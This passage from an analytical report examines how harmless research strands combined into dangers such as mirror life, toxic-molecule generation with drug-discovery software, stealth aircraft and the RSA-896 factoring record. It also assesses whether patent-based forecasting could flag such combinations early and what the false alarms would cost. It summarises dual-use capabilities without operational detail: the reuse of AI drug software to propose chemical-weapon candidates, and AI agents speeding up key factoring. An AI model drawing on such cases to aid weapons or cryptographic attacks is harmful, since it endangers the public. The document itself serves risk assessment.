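Some scientists still doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. Antibiotics would help patients more than forests or crops, however, so they would address only part of the danger. His point about immunity is more serious, because the case for catastrophe depends on how immune systems would respond. Ireland reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is funding experiments on this question, which researchers can study using only mirror molecules.

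Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and worries that speculation will hold back useful medicine. His objection is mostly about timing. The scientists who warned about mirror organisms also think the capability is distant and want the medical work to continue.

### Drug-discovery software and toxic molecules

Drug developers use software to propose new molecules, and they use toxicity data to discard the harmful ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used the same tools to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new structures that it predicted to be toxic.

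The software came from efforts to find medicines, and the toxicity data from efforts to protect patients. The company had used them together for years. It carried out the exercise for a conference organised by the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. According to VICE's *Researchers Tweak Pharmaceutical AI to Create 40,000 Biowarfare Agents*, the team first presented the results there. The capability existed before anyone considered the danger.

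People easily exaggerated the result, as VICE's headline did. Urbina and colleagues generated chemical structures on a computer, but did not make the chemicals or work out whether anyone could. Their demonstration removed one obstacle to producing a chemical weapon, which still takes ingredients, equipment and skill. Many of the proposed molecules may also be impossible to make or less toxic than predicted.

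The case is more useful as evidence about monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina said that the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before". An observer who could see only the computer activity would have taken it for an ordinary drug search.

The specialised software of 2022, which ran on a 2015 Mac, is now dated, but the concern it raised remains. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US officials to assess whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then leading AI developers had begun to test their general-purpose models for similar risks.

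### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft show how a rival can use openly published theory. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book on how waves scatter from the edges of objects. Radar detects an aircraft by the waves it reflects, and the usual approximation at the time treated each illuminated patch of surface as part of an endless flat plane. This works well in the middle of a large panel but poorly near its edges. Ufimtsev's method adds a correction:

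total scattered wave = wave from the surfaces, treated as flat planes + correction for the edges

Soviet authorities allowed Ufimtsev to publish his theory, and the US Air Force had an English translation by 1971. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Lockheed, used the theory in a computer program that predicted how strongly a given shape would appear on radar. The first stealth aircraft had faceted surfaces because computers of the day could handle flat panels much more easily than curves. Lockheed's prototype flew in December 1977, about 15 years after Ufimtsev's book, and the F-117 attack aircraft followed in 1981. The US government did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988.

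Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that developed the stealth aircraft, gives Ufimtsev great credit in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994), written with Leo Janos. The popular account that Soviet theory plus American computing produced stealth is broadly right, but Lockheed also needed radar-absorbing materials and flight-control computers that could keep an unstable shape in the air. Engineers also still had to come up with the designs that Ufimtsev's equations let them compare.

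Overholser and his colleagues were deliberately building a military capability, so the result surprised only the Soviet Union. The Soviets had invested heavily in radar and had the theory first, yet there is little sign that their officials saw the threat in time. The translation was a visible clue that the US Air Force was interested in the subject, but air forces translate many technical books, and most lead to no such capability.

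### The RSA-896 factoring record

RSA is a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages or forge the user's signature. Mathematicians test how large the numbers need to be by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits (binary digits) from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number using Claude.

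Neither record needed a new theory of factoring. AI coding agents adapted open-source software to run on graphics chips and then ran it on idle machines. Researchers had written the software partly to learn which keys were safe. The chips were developed for video games and later for AI, and companies had built the agents to speed up ordinary programming.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of what the record means for longer keys. For the best general factoring method, the work needed to factor a number N grows approximately as

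exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. A thirtyfold increase is a large obstacle for a university but a much smaller one for a company with a large data centre. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with such fleets of chips.

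Cryptographers had long expected this. The US standards agency barred federal agencies from using 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013. Unlike biologists, cryptographers had a public series of records that measured progress towards a known danger in a single number. Even so, the series was of little use for predicting the timing, since it didn't move for six years and then jumped twice in a month.

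The agents' contribution also matters for other fields. The software and the chips had both been available for years, and only the tedious work of fitting them together remained. If agents can do that work easily, capabilities will emerge sooner after their last component becomes available, and forecasters who rely on past delays will expect more warning than they get.

### Mousepox, a surprise from a single project

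In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia reported in the *Journal of Virology* that their modified mousepox virus had killed mice that are naturally resistant to the disease, and even some they had vaccinated. They had been trying to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make the animals infertile. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result raised the fear that someone might attempt a similar change in a human virus.

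The scientists recognised the danger only once they had the result. But unlike the research behind mirror life, this experiment was done entirely by one team, so a review committee could have examined it in a single proposal.

In their reply, *Creation of killer poxvirus could have been predicted* (2001), Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued that earlier research on viruses and immunity had pointed to the outcome. If they were right, the team that made the virus had combined findings from several literatures without seeing what they implied together. With the right immunologist, a committee might have caught this danger, and the 2019 workshop on mirror life might have caught the danger of mirror life.

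### The cases nobody noticed

These four cases are known because somebody noticed the danger and made it public. The list omits any dangerous combinations that nobody has recognised or that a government has recognised and kept secret. The four cases are equally consistent with a total of five or 500, so they cannot show how often people miss dangerous combinations.

The same problem means that an average over known cases would probably overstate how much warning people usually get. A combination that nobody foresaw may be hard to trace afterwards to the harmless research behind it, so the known cases may include too many like mirror life, where the warning came at least a decade early.

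False alarms are missing too. Scientists must have worried about many combinations that proved harmless, but few people write histories of those. Mirror life could itself prove to be a false alarm if the immune system can cope with it. It also matters how many other topics Open Philanthropy's staff examined before they found one this alarming, because a similar effort elsewhere would need far more patience if the number was 500 than if it was five.

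A method that ecologists use to count fish could give an estimate of the number missed. Two teams would search separately for dangerous combinations. The estimated total would be the number found by one team times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both. If the teams found 20 and 15, with five in common, the estimated total would be 60. Together they would have found 30, so they would have missed about half. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every combination is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would probably find the obvious ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The lists would also be information hazards.

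Mirror life shows that people can identify a potentially dangerous combination before its components exist, even if the size of the danger remains uncertain. It also shows that leading specialists can miss the potential harm on their own, since some had applied for funding to create mirror life. In both this case and the toxic-molecule exercise, people began to examine the risk properly only after someone from outside the line of research asked about misuse. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that it matters who asks researchers about misuse, and when.

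| Case | What people combined | Original purposes | Who first saw the danger | Warning before the capability existed | Visible sign beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | Mirror molecules and enzymes; methods for building synthetic cells | Longer-lasting drugs; understanding and using cells | Purdue chemists in 1992, in passing; Esvelt, Relman and others from 2019 | At least a decade, by expert estimate; the capability does not exist yet | First mirror protein in 1992; a 2019 grant to build mirror cells |
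| Toxic-molecule software | Software that proposes molecules; toxicity data | Finding medicines; protecting patients | The developers, while preparing for a Swiss conference | None | Routine use of both in drug discovery |
| Stealth aircraft | Diffraction theory; computing; absorbent materials; flight control | Physics and engineering, some of it military | US engineers, who wanted the capability; little sign that Soviet officials did | None known on the Soviet side; about 15 years from theory to prototype | Ufimtsev's book of 1962 and its US translation |
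| RSA-896 | Open-source factoring software; graphics chips; AI coding agents | Testing key safety; games and AI; ordinary programming | Cryptographers, who had long expected 1024-bit keys to weaken | More than a decade for 1024-bit keys | A public series of factoring records |
| Mousepox (contrast) | A virus and findings about immunity, within one project | Controlling mouse plagues | The scientists themselves, after the result | None | Earlier published research, according to Müllbacher and Lobigs |

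## Can patent data reveal a new combination before it is recognised?

Working out how dangerous mirror life might be took about five years of reading and personal contacts. A computer can go through millions of patents in far less time. If patent records showed two technologies becoming more closely related before anyone had combined them, experts could start asking about harm sooner.

Researchers use backtests to check whether patent data can reveal a new combination early. They apply a forecasting method to old patents, aiming to use only what people knew at the time, and compare the forecasts with what inventors did next. The published scores are high, but old patent records contain a good deal of later knowledge, and the methods do best at predicting combinations that many inventors went on to use.

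### Grouping patents by the fields that cite them

An early attempt came from Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction of Emerging Technologies*. They assumed that a patent's role in technology shows in which fields later cite it. They divided technology into 36 broad fields, such as coating, optics and biotechnology, and took four steps:

1. For each patent, they added up the citations it had received from each of the 36 fields. A citation counted for less if the citing patent cited many others.
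2. They set the total for the patent's own field to zero, because they were interested in links between fields.
3. They scaled the 36 totals so that their squares added up to 1.
4. They measured how far apart the resulting lists were and grouped patents with similar ones.

Suppose a textile patent has citation totals of 10 from its own field, 3 from coating and 4 from surgical instruments. Dropping the 10 and dividing the others by 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²) gives 0.6 for coating and 0.8 for surgical instruments. A patent with totals of 30 and 40 from the same two fields gets the same two values, so the distance between the patents is zero even though one has ten times the citations. A patent that only coating patents cite has the values 1 and 0, which puts it about 0.89 away from both. The method therefore groups patents by the mix of fields that cite them, regardless of their subject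 or how often they are cited.

Analysts can group patents by starting with each one on its own and repeatedly merging the most similar groups, which produces a tree. They can then compare trees from different dates. A new branch might be a technology that the patent office has no class for yet.

### A class for fabrics

Érdi and colleagues tested the method on the field of agriculture, food and textiles. At the start of 1991 the field had 18,833 patents, of which 7,671 had citations from other fields. When they cut the tree into seven groups, one closely matched class 442, for woven, knitted and other fabrics, which the patent office created only in 1997. Membership in the group and membership in the later class had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match.

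The fabric group must have formed before the test began, so the apparent six years' warning doesn't show how early the method would have found it. The group was already the most clearly separated branch of the 1991 tree, and the correlation hardly changed over the period in which the technology was supposedly emerging (0.90 in 1994, 0.85 in 1997 and 0.92 at the end of 1999). The test also doesn't show that anyone in 1991 needed to be told that fabrics were a distinct technology.

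Érdi and colleagues also chose this field partly because it contained a recently created class to test against, so they already knew what the method should find. A fair test would run the method on all 36 fields and count how many promising groups never became a class. The researchers call their work a proof of concept. They recommend that experts check any small group the method suggests, because changing a few patents can rearrange even large branches of the tree.

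The method also leaves out the 59% of patents in the field that had no citations from outside it. A patent on a new component would start out in this group, since other inventors need time to find it and cite it.

It is also doubtful that class 442 was a new combination. In *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, Lafond and Kim (2018) traced which classes the patent office took older patents from when it filled new ones. Of the 2,654 patents from 1976 onwards that it moved into class 442, 2,615 came from class 428. The oldest patent in class 442 is Charles Goodyear's 1845 patent for applying rubber to woven cloth. Lafond and Kim conclude that the office was dividing up an old branch of knowledge that had grown.

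Lafond and Kim's reading is open to question because class 428 covers "stock material or miscellaneous articles", which may well include combinations that fit nowhere else. They also looked only at each patent's main class, so they would have missed any mixing recorded in its secondary codes. But the official definition describes class 442 as an integral part of class 428, which supports their reading.

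Splits of this kind are common. In about two thirds of the classes created after 1976, more than 90% of the older patents came from one parent class. Some splits were made for practical reasons. The office broke up its organic chemistry class partly because examiners found it too large to search. A method that predicts new classes may therefore be predicting which existing classes examiners will find too large to search.

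Class 506 would make a better test. It covers combinatorial chemistry, the technique of making and screening large collections of compounds, and the office created it in 2007. Of the 1,089 patents from 1976 onwards that moved there, 579 came from molecular biology and microbiology, 127 from analytical and immunological testing, and 69 from chemical apparatus. Lafond and Kim see combinatorial chemistry as a branch of chemistry that grew out of contact with other technologies, including computing.

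### Later knowledge in old records

A test of what could have been forecast in 1991 should use the classes that patents had in 1991. Researchers usually download the current files, in which many old patents have been reclassified. Lafond and Kim found that 40% of the patents from 1976 are now in a different main class. They warn that anyone who uses today's classes to test a forecast "uses knowledge of the future to predict the future".

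The fabric test probably has this problem. Érdi and colleagues show six classes in the field of agriculture, food and textiles, including class 442 but not class 428. Nearly all the newer fabric patents were in class 428 until 1997, so someone working in 1991 would have found them in a different field and would not have grouped them with food and farming patents. They seem to be in the sample only because of their later classification.

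The new label may also have made the fabric patents easier to separate. Patents that stayed in class 428 would keep citing the fabric patents that had left it. Because the two classes now belong to different fields, those citations count as coming from outside the field, which would give the fabric patents a distinctive citation profile. If so, the method was partly detecting which patents used to be in class 428.

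Repeating the test with the original labels would settle the matter, and the data for this exist. Lafond and Kim recovered the original main class of 99.45% of patents since 1976 from the patents' front pages. They doubt that reclassification seriously distorts most research on patents. It is a bigger problem for forecasting, though, because the patent office tends to reclassify influential patents. Patents that changed class average about 24 citations, compared with about 10 for the rest. Part of this gap is due to age, but it mostly persists when comparing patents from the same year and original class.

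### Predicting sets of two or more technologies

Huang and colleagues, whose counts of new combinations since 1984 were given earlier, also tried to predict which combinations would come next. Their method handles combinations of any size, while most forecasters work with pairs.

Patent data can reveal a new combination only if real combinations can be separated from coincidences. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the number of patents that contain a combination by the number expected if inventors chose each technology independently.

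Suppose there are 1,000,000 patents, of which 10,000 involve technology A and 5,000 involve technology B. A appears in 1% of all patents, so by chance it should appear in 1% of B's patents, which is 50. If 200 patents involve both, the ratio is 200/50 = 4. Any ratio above 1 counts as more overlap than expected by chance. The test also requires a combination to be fairly common, since two rare technologies can get a high ratio from a single patent.

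The ratio is harder to interpret for larger sets. Suppose technology C appears on 20,000 patents, or 2% of the total. By chance, A, B and C would be expected together on one patent. But if C has no special link with the other two, it should appear on 2% of the 200 patents that combine A and B, which is four. The set of three then also has a ratio of 4, due entirely to the link between A and B. Some apparent three-way combinations may therefore be established pairs with a common technology added.

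For each candidate set, the researchers calculate features that might predict whether inventors will combine its technologies. Some measure how closely the technologies are connected, such as how many other technologies both have been combined with and how similar their patents' wording is. Another of these measures comes from a simulated random walk. The walk starts at one technology, moves to a combination that includes it, then to another technology in that combination, and sometimes jumps back to the start. The more often it reaches a second technology, the closer the two are, even if nobody has combined them directly.

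Other features describe the technologies themselves, such as how often later patents cite them and their market value, estimated from how the stock market reacted when their owners received patents. The technologies in new combinations had more citations than those in the comparison sets, but lower market value. Huang and colleagues suggest that the most valuable technologies tend to be mature and specialised, with less room for new uses. Monitoring that focused on technologies with high market value might therefore miss new combinations.

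A random forest then turns the features into a probability. It is a standard program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions.

Huang and colleagues kept the data in chronological order. For the latest test, they trained the program on features from 1999–2003 and 2004–2008, and on the combinations that appeared in the five years after each period. They used data from 2009–2013 to adjust its settings, then gave it the features from 2014–2018 and checked its predictions against patents filed in 2019–2023.

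This prevents the program from training on the outcomes it has to predict, but it doesn't remove later knowledge from the labels. The study uses the Cooperative Patent Classification, which the US and European patent offices announced only in 2010, so patent offices must have given the older patents their codes afterwards. This later knowledge probably affects the results less than in the fabric test, because the study uses broad subclasses and its latest test relies on recent patents.

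### How to read the scores

Forecasters describe their results with a few standard measures. In a hypothetical set of 400 candidate combinations, inventors later make 100. A program flags 110 of the 400, including 90 of the 100 that inventors later make.

- Precision is the share of flagged candidates that are real. Here it is 90/110, or about 82%.
- Recall is the share of real combinations that the program flags, here 90/100, or 90%.

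Raising recall usually lowers precision. A program that flags every combination has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only the combination it rates most likely tends to have high precision but poor recall. The best threshold for flagging depends on how harmful a missed combination is compared with a false alarm, so researchers often prefer scores that cover every possible threshold.

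AUC-ROC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen real combination above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the program flags more candidates until it has found every real one. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of candidates that are real, which is 0.25 in this example.

In the latest period, Huang and colleagues' program scored well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.96 and an AUPRC of 0.92, but the test was easier than real monitoring. For every real combination, the researchers made three false ones by keeping half of its technologies and replacing the rest at random, so one candidate in four was real. In practice the share would be tiny, which would sharply lower precision.

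The latest test also included only 381 real combinations, compared with 1,978 in the previous period, because the patent office had not yet decided many of the applications from 2019–2023. Some of the combinations counted as false may turn out to be real once it decides the rest.

"New" also means only that a combination did not pass the statistical test in the previous five years, so inventors may have used it occasionally for decades. In their list of likely future combinations, Huang and colleagues give one of the highest probabilities, 0.92, to organic compounds with micro-organisms and enzymes, a combination already familiar to biochemists. The program is better described as predicting which combinations will become common.

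Some combinations don't appear in the data because the subclasses are so broad. The subclass for micro-organisms and enzymes also includes genetic engineering. A patent that put an unusual enzyme into a synthetic cell might therefore count as a single technology, and the program would have no combination to predict.

### Citations predict better than past combinations

The most useful result for a monitor comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of calculating the connections between technologies. One uses the codes that appear on the same patent, and the other uses the codes of the earlier patents that a patent cites. A patent for a hearing aid might have codes only for hearing aids, but cite one patent on batteries and another on sound filters. Only the second method would connect batteries with sound filters.

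In all three main test periods, the program did better with co-citation than with co-classification, and best with both. The random walk through co-cited technologies was the most important single feature. Its link with later combination strengthened unevenly over time.

This makes sense if inventors draw on two fields before anyone produces an invention that belongs to both. A monitor should therefore look at what new patents cite together, rather than wait for a patent that carries both fields' codes. The same reasoning might apply to scientific papers, which appear sooner and cover basic research, but the study didn't test them.

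The advantage is not large, since even the weaker version scored above 0.80 on most measures. Huang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant over 100 repeated runs. But every run used the same real combinations and changed only the false ones, so the repetition doesn't show that the result would hold for other real combinations. The agreement between the three periods is better evidence that it would.

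Érdi and colleagues point out that lawyers and patent examiners also add citations, so citations aren't a direct record of what inventors were thinking. An examiner who cites work from two fields may have noticed a connection that the inventor missed. That makes little difference to a forecaster, as long as the connection predicts what comes next.

### Changes in language before the first joint patent

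The wording of patents may give an even earlier sign. In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of technologies that had never appeared on the same patent but whose patents used increasingly similar language.

The researchers added about 7,200 technology codes to a small language model's vocabulary, as if they were words. They then trained the model on patent titles and abstracts followed by the patents' codes. The model learned to fill in missing words from the surrounding ones, so its representation of each code reflects the language that appears with it. A code gets a separate representation for every patent it is on. To compare two technologies, the researchers average the similarity of the most similar 1% of their representations. Two technologies can therefore count as close if they share one use, even if most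 of their uses are quite different.

In the strictest test, Fenoaltea and colleagues used the similarity between technologies in patents from 2019–2023 to predict which pairs would first combine in 2024, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.94. A language model roughly 25 times larger, which represented each technology by the average of its patents, reached about 0.86 at best.

This test is much closer to real monitoring than one with three false candidates for every real one. The codes form about 26 million pairs, and only 0.0025% to 0.005% of them, at most 1,300, were real combinations. But AUC-ROC doesn't depend on how rare the real combinations are, so the score alone can't show how many false alarms a user would have to read.

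Fenoaltea and colleagues were also more careful to keep later knowledge out of their tests. They tested on patents from 2006 onwards, when the classification followed one consistent version. They acknowledge that some of their tests were not strictly fair, because the language models had already been trained on patents from the years they were predicting. The test on 2024 avoids this, as no model had trained on patents from that year. Backtests that use a recent general-purpose AI model have the same problem, since its training data may include the outcome.

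Their most striking claim is that the signal appears almost 20 years in advance. Pairs of technologies that first combined in 2023 already used more similar language in 2006 than random pairs did. But this is an average, and many pairs that never combined must also have been similar in 2006. Early similarity shows that two technologies are closely related, but not when they might combine. The similarity did rise steadily as 2023 approached, which might help with timing, but nobody could have told in 2010 whether a given pair would combine in three years or thirteen.

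The model is also built to find combinations that catch on. A pair counted as real only if its two codes appeared together much more often than their popularity would explain. If one team joined two widely used technologies and nobody followed, the test would not count the combination. This is sensible for a company looking for the next market, but a dangerous combination might need to happen only once to cause harm.

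The method works only for pairs, and its signal comes from thousands of patents together, so it can't identify a particular patent as evidence. An official who received a warning based on this method would have to take it largely on trust or ask experts to work out what it meant.

Some forecasts begin only after the first patent combining two technologies exists. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) describes a method that uses data from a pairing's first year to predict how inventors will reuse it over the next two decades. Such a prediction would come too late to warn of the first use, but it could help experts decide which of many new pairings to examine in the years before most people notice them.

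### Defence researchers and companies

*Text and dynamic network analysis for measuring technological convergence* (Giordano, Chiarello and colleagues, 2023) used the text of defence patents to map how technologies come together over time. The study aimed to measure convergence, and mapping past convergence falls some way short of forecasting new combinations.

*Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent project, which involved staff at the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. The researchers used language models to extract simple statements about technologies from 278,625 research preprints and 9,793 US patent applications. Each statement has a subject, a relation and an object. They joined the statements into a network and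 looked for topics that increasingly appeared together.

Working from full text avoids the wait for official labels, which can be long. Sternfeld and colleagues note that a major database of research papers still had no terms for many of the techniques behind ChatGPT a year after its release. Preprints also appear much sooner than patents.

Their test has the same weakness as the one on fabrics. They studied large language models, which were already known to have changed the field, and chose the subject categories and years to match the developments that led to them. They included only patent applications that mentioned large language models in the title or abstract. A monitor working in 2017 would not have known to choose those categories or that search term.

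Companies use similar methods to look for products. In *A novel three-step approach to forecast firm-specific technology convergence opportunity*, Gu, Chen and Wu (2026) made predictions for Sanhua, a Chinese manufacturer of parts for air conditioning and vehicle cooling. The AUPRC was 0.59 when they used only basic patent statistics, such as the numbers of patents, inventors and citations. It rose to 0.68 when they added text and the network of past combinations, and to 0.70 when they combined several programs.

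That is well below the 0.92 that Huang and colleagues reported, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUPRC depends on the share of candidates that are real. The studies also rely on different information. In the Sanhua study, network features accounted for 63% of the program's total feature importance and text for only 16%. Fenoaltea and colleagues instead trained a language model on patents' text and codes, without separate network measures. The best source of information may depend on the field and on how much of the text's meaning a method can capture.

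Gu and colleagues then asked an AI model, DeepSeek R1, to rank more detailed opportunities within one of the predicted pairs. Its ranking largely agreed with one they had calculated from a formula. They take this as a sign that AI could replace human experts at this stage, but they did not compare either ranking with what inventors later did, so both could be wrong. Some filter of this kind would certainly be needed, because the method identified 2,904 pairs of technologies with high potential to combine for just one company and two target markets.

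## How many false alarms would a monitor raise?

A forecasting program that does well in a backtest could still raise more false alarms than its users can handle. The number depends on how often the program is wrong and on the base rate, which is the share of candidates it should flag.

### One program, two base rates

Huang and colleagues' tests had three false combinations for every real one, so the 1,978 new combinations from 2014 to 2018 would come with 5,934 false ones. Suppose a program catches 85% of the real combinations and flags 5% of the false ones.

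Both rates are assumptions, but they are realistic for a related task. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, three researchers screened 800 abstracts for relevant papers. They caught 72% to 78% of the relevant ones and wrongly kept about 4% of the others. One language model, GPT-4o, caught 91% and wrongly kept about 10%.

On the test data, the program flags 1,681 real combinations and 297 false ones, so its precision is 1,681/(1,681 + 297), or 85%. A working monitor would have to check every possible combination. The 634 technologies in the study form 634 × 633/2 = 200,661 pairs and 634 × 633 × 632/6 = 42,272,584 triples. About one in 21,500 of these combinations would be real.

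| | Test data | All pairs and triples | All pairs and triples, better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real combinations | 1,978 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| False combinations | 5,934 | 42,471,267 | 42,471,267 |
| Assumed false positive rate | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Real combinations flagged | 1,681 | 1,681 | 1,681 |
| False alarms | 297 | about 2.1 million | about 42,000 |
| Precision | 85% | 0.08% | 4% |

The same program's warnings are right 85% of the time on the test data but less than 0.1% of the time on the full set. Over five years, 2.1 million false alarms would be more than 1,100 a day. Flagging every new combination of codes in US patents would produce only about 200 alarms a day. For half of the program's warnings to be right, it could flag only about one in 25,000 false combinations.

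The actual false positive rate could be well below 5%, because the test was harder than the real task in one respect. Each false combination in the test kept half the technologies of a real one, so many looked plausible. Most of the 42 million triples are less plausible, such as brushes, bookbinding and nuclear reactors, and a program should easily reject them. Nobody has measured the rate on the full set. Huang and colleagues scored only variants of existing combinations even when they forecast future ones, making ten variants of each by replacing half its technologies.

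Larger sets of technologies make monitoring harder. By 2014–2018, the combinations that passed the researchers' statistical test contained 3.11 technologies on average, so some of the 1,978 must have had four or more. A monitor limited to pairs and triples would miss those. Including sets of four would add 6.7 billion candidates and, even at a 0.1% false positive rate, 6.7 million false alarms.

The probabilities that such a program gives also depend on the base rate in its training data. Huang and colleagues' forecast gave the pairing of organic compounds with micro-organisms and enzymes a probability of 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1. The program was trained on data where the odds of a candidate being real were 1 to 3, but among all pairs and triples they are about 1 to 21,500. Adjusting for the difference gives odds of 11.5 × 3/21,500, or about 0.0016 to 1. The odds for such a familiar pairing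 are much higher than that, but a user should not read a score of 0.92 as a 92% chance.

### How many would be dangerous?

In this example, a combination counts as real if inventors go on to use it fairly often, so a safety monitor would need another filter to find the dangerous ones. If one new combination in 1,000 were dangerous, about two of the 1,978 would be, and the program would catch 1.7 of them on average. Its users would sort through about 26,000 warnings for each dangerous combination at the lower false positive rate, and nearly 1.3 million at the higher one.

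The one in 1,000 figure is also an assumption, and the available evidence can check it only loosely. US patent office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive topics and refer some to defence and other agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order, which stops the inventor from disclosing the invention. About 50 of 600,000 applications a year lead to secrecy orders, or one in 12,000, according to a court motion by two federal unions reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

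The unions wanted to show that security was a minor part of the office's work, and their figure was out of date. New secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in 2024, according to patent office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal year 2025, up 2% on the year before. The 2024 rate was therefore about one new order per 1,300 new applications.

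That is close to the assumed rate, but most of these orders cover work that the government did itself or paid for, so it probably already knew about the inventions. Nestor (2026) calculates in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that only about 15 new orders a year fall on private inventors, or roughly one for every 31,000 applications. If new combinations were dangerous at that rate, a dangerous one would reach the monitor about every 80 years.

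However, secrecy orders are a poor measure of danger. Much of the eightfold rise between 2020 and 2024 must reflect what officials chose to protect, because inventions did not become eight times as dangerous in those years. The current list of topics is secret, but Nestor describes one from 1971 that included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons.

*High Risk Research* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in dual-use policy. Since 2018, NIH has referred four projects for the higher-level review meant for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. That is probably about one in several hundred, though the yearly totals may count some projects more than once. Because these projects already involved dangerous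 organisms or toxins, a rate of one in 1,000 looks high for technology as a whole.

### What expert review would cost

A first reading takes only a few minutes. The unions' motion put the patent office's security check at little more than two minutes per application, and *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* allows three minutes for a researcher to rate an abstract. Suppose an expert spends three minutes on each warning and forwards 75% of the dangerous combinations and 4% of the harmless ones, rates similar to those of the human readers in the abstract-screening test. Another expert then spends an eight-hour day studying each one forwarded.

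| For five years of patents | 5% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings to read | 2.1 million | 44,000 | 1,978 |
| Hours of first reading | 106,000 | 2,200 | 99 |
| Candidates studied for a day | 85,000 | 1,770 | 81 |
| Working years in total (2,000 hours each) | 393 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous combinations found, out of two | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

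The review would take fewer than two full-time experts at the lower false positive rate and about 80 at the higher one. A large government could fund 80 if it thought the danger serious enough, so the number of false alarms doesn't rule out a monitor. But anyone planning one should first measure the false positive rate on a random sample of all possible combinations.

The estimate depends much more on whether a day is long enough to judge a candidate. Patent office screeners can work quickly because they compare each application with a list and leave other agencies to judge harm. A combination that nobody has thought of will not be on any list. Experts spent years on mirror life, and an immunologist's reasonable first answer would have cleared it. If each candidate that survived the first reading took a month of study instead of a day, the total at the lower false positive rate would rise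 from eight working years to about 140.

False alarms also disrupt researchers' work. In 2025, after a presidential order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", NIH's leaders asked its infectious-disease institute to list projects that might meet the definition. According to NIH's own account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the institute's staff removed the projects they judged not to qualify, and NIH's principal deputy director then ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis awards, for basic research meant to help find new treatments and vaccines.

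### Familiar combinations score highest

The cost estimate assumes that the program catches dangerous combinations as often as ordinary ones. It would probably miss more of the dangerous ones, because it gives higher scores to technologies that are already closely related.

Huang and colleagues measured how the chance of combination, y, rises with the similarity of two or more technologies, x. They fitted the curve y = ax^b, in which a larger b means similarity matters more. For similarity in the wording of patents, b was between 1.9 and 3.2, depending on the period. With the 2009–2013 value of 2.14, halving the similarity cuts the chance of combination by about 77%. In those years, b was below 1 for every measure based on technologies' connections through patents and citations.

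The false combinations used in training probably strengthen the preference. Half the technologies in each were random, so the combinations tended to be odd. A program trained on them learns to give odd combinations low scores, and a real combination of distant technologies can look much like a false one.

The forecast's highest-scoring combinations include vehicle lights with optical parts, several chipmaking processes, and medical implants with the shaping of plastics. These are sensible predictions for a company planning its next product, but any specialist in those fields could have suggested them. A safety monitor needs to find combinations that specialists would miss.

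The program also tends to lower a combination's score if it includes chemistry, because chemistry's share of new combinations has fallen since the 1980s. In the patent system, chemistry includes micro-organisms and genetic engineering. The effect can't be overwhelming, since the combination of organic compounds with micro-organisms still ranked near the top. But a program trained on all patents may give lower scores to a field that matters greatly for safety simply because computing has grown faster.

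Similarity is a reasonable guide to what inventors will do next, and most combinations of distant technologies will produce nothing useful. But Huang and colleagues also found that, over time, new combinations have involved technologies described in less similar wording. The familiar combinations that are easiest to predict may therefore make up a shrinking share of what inventors produce.

### Would a ranked list be enough?

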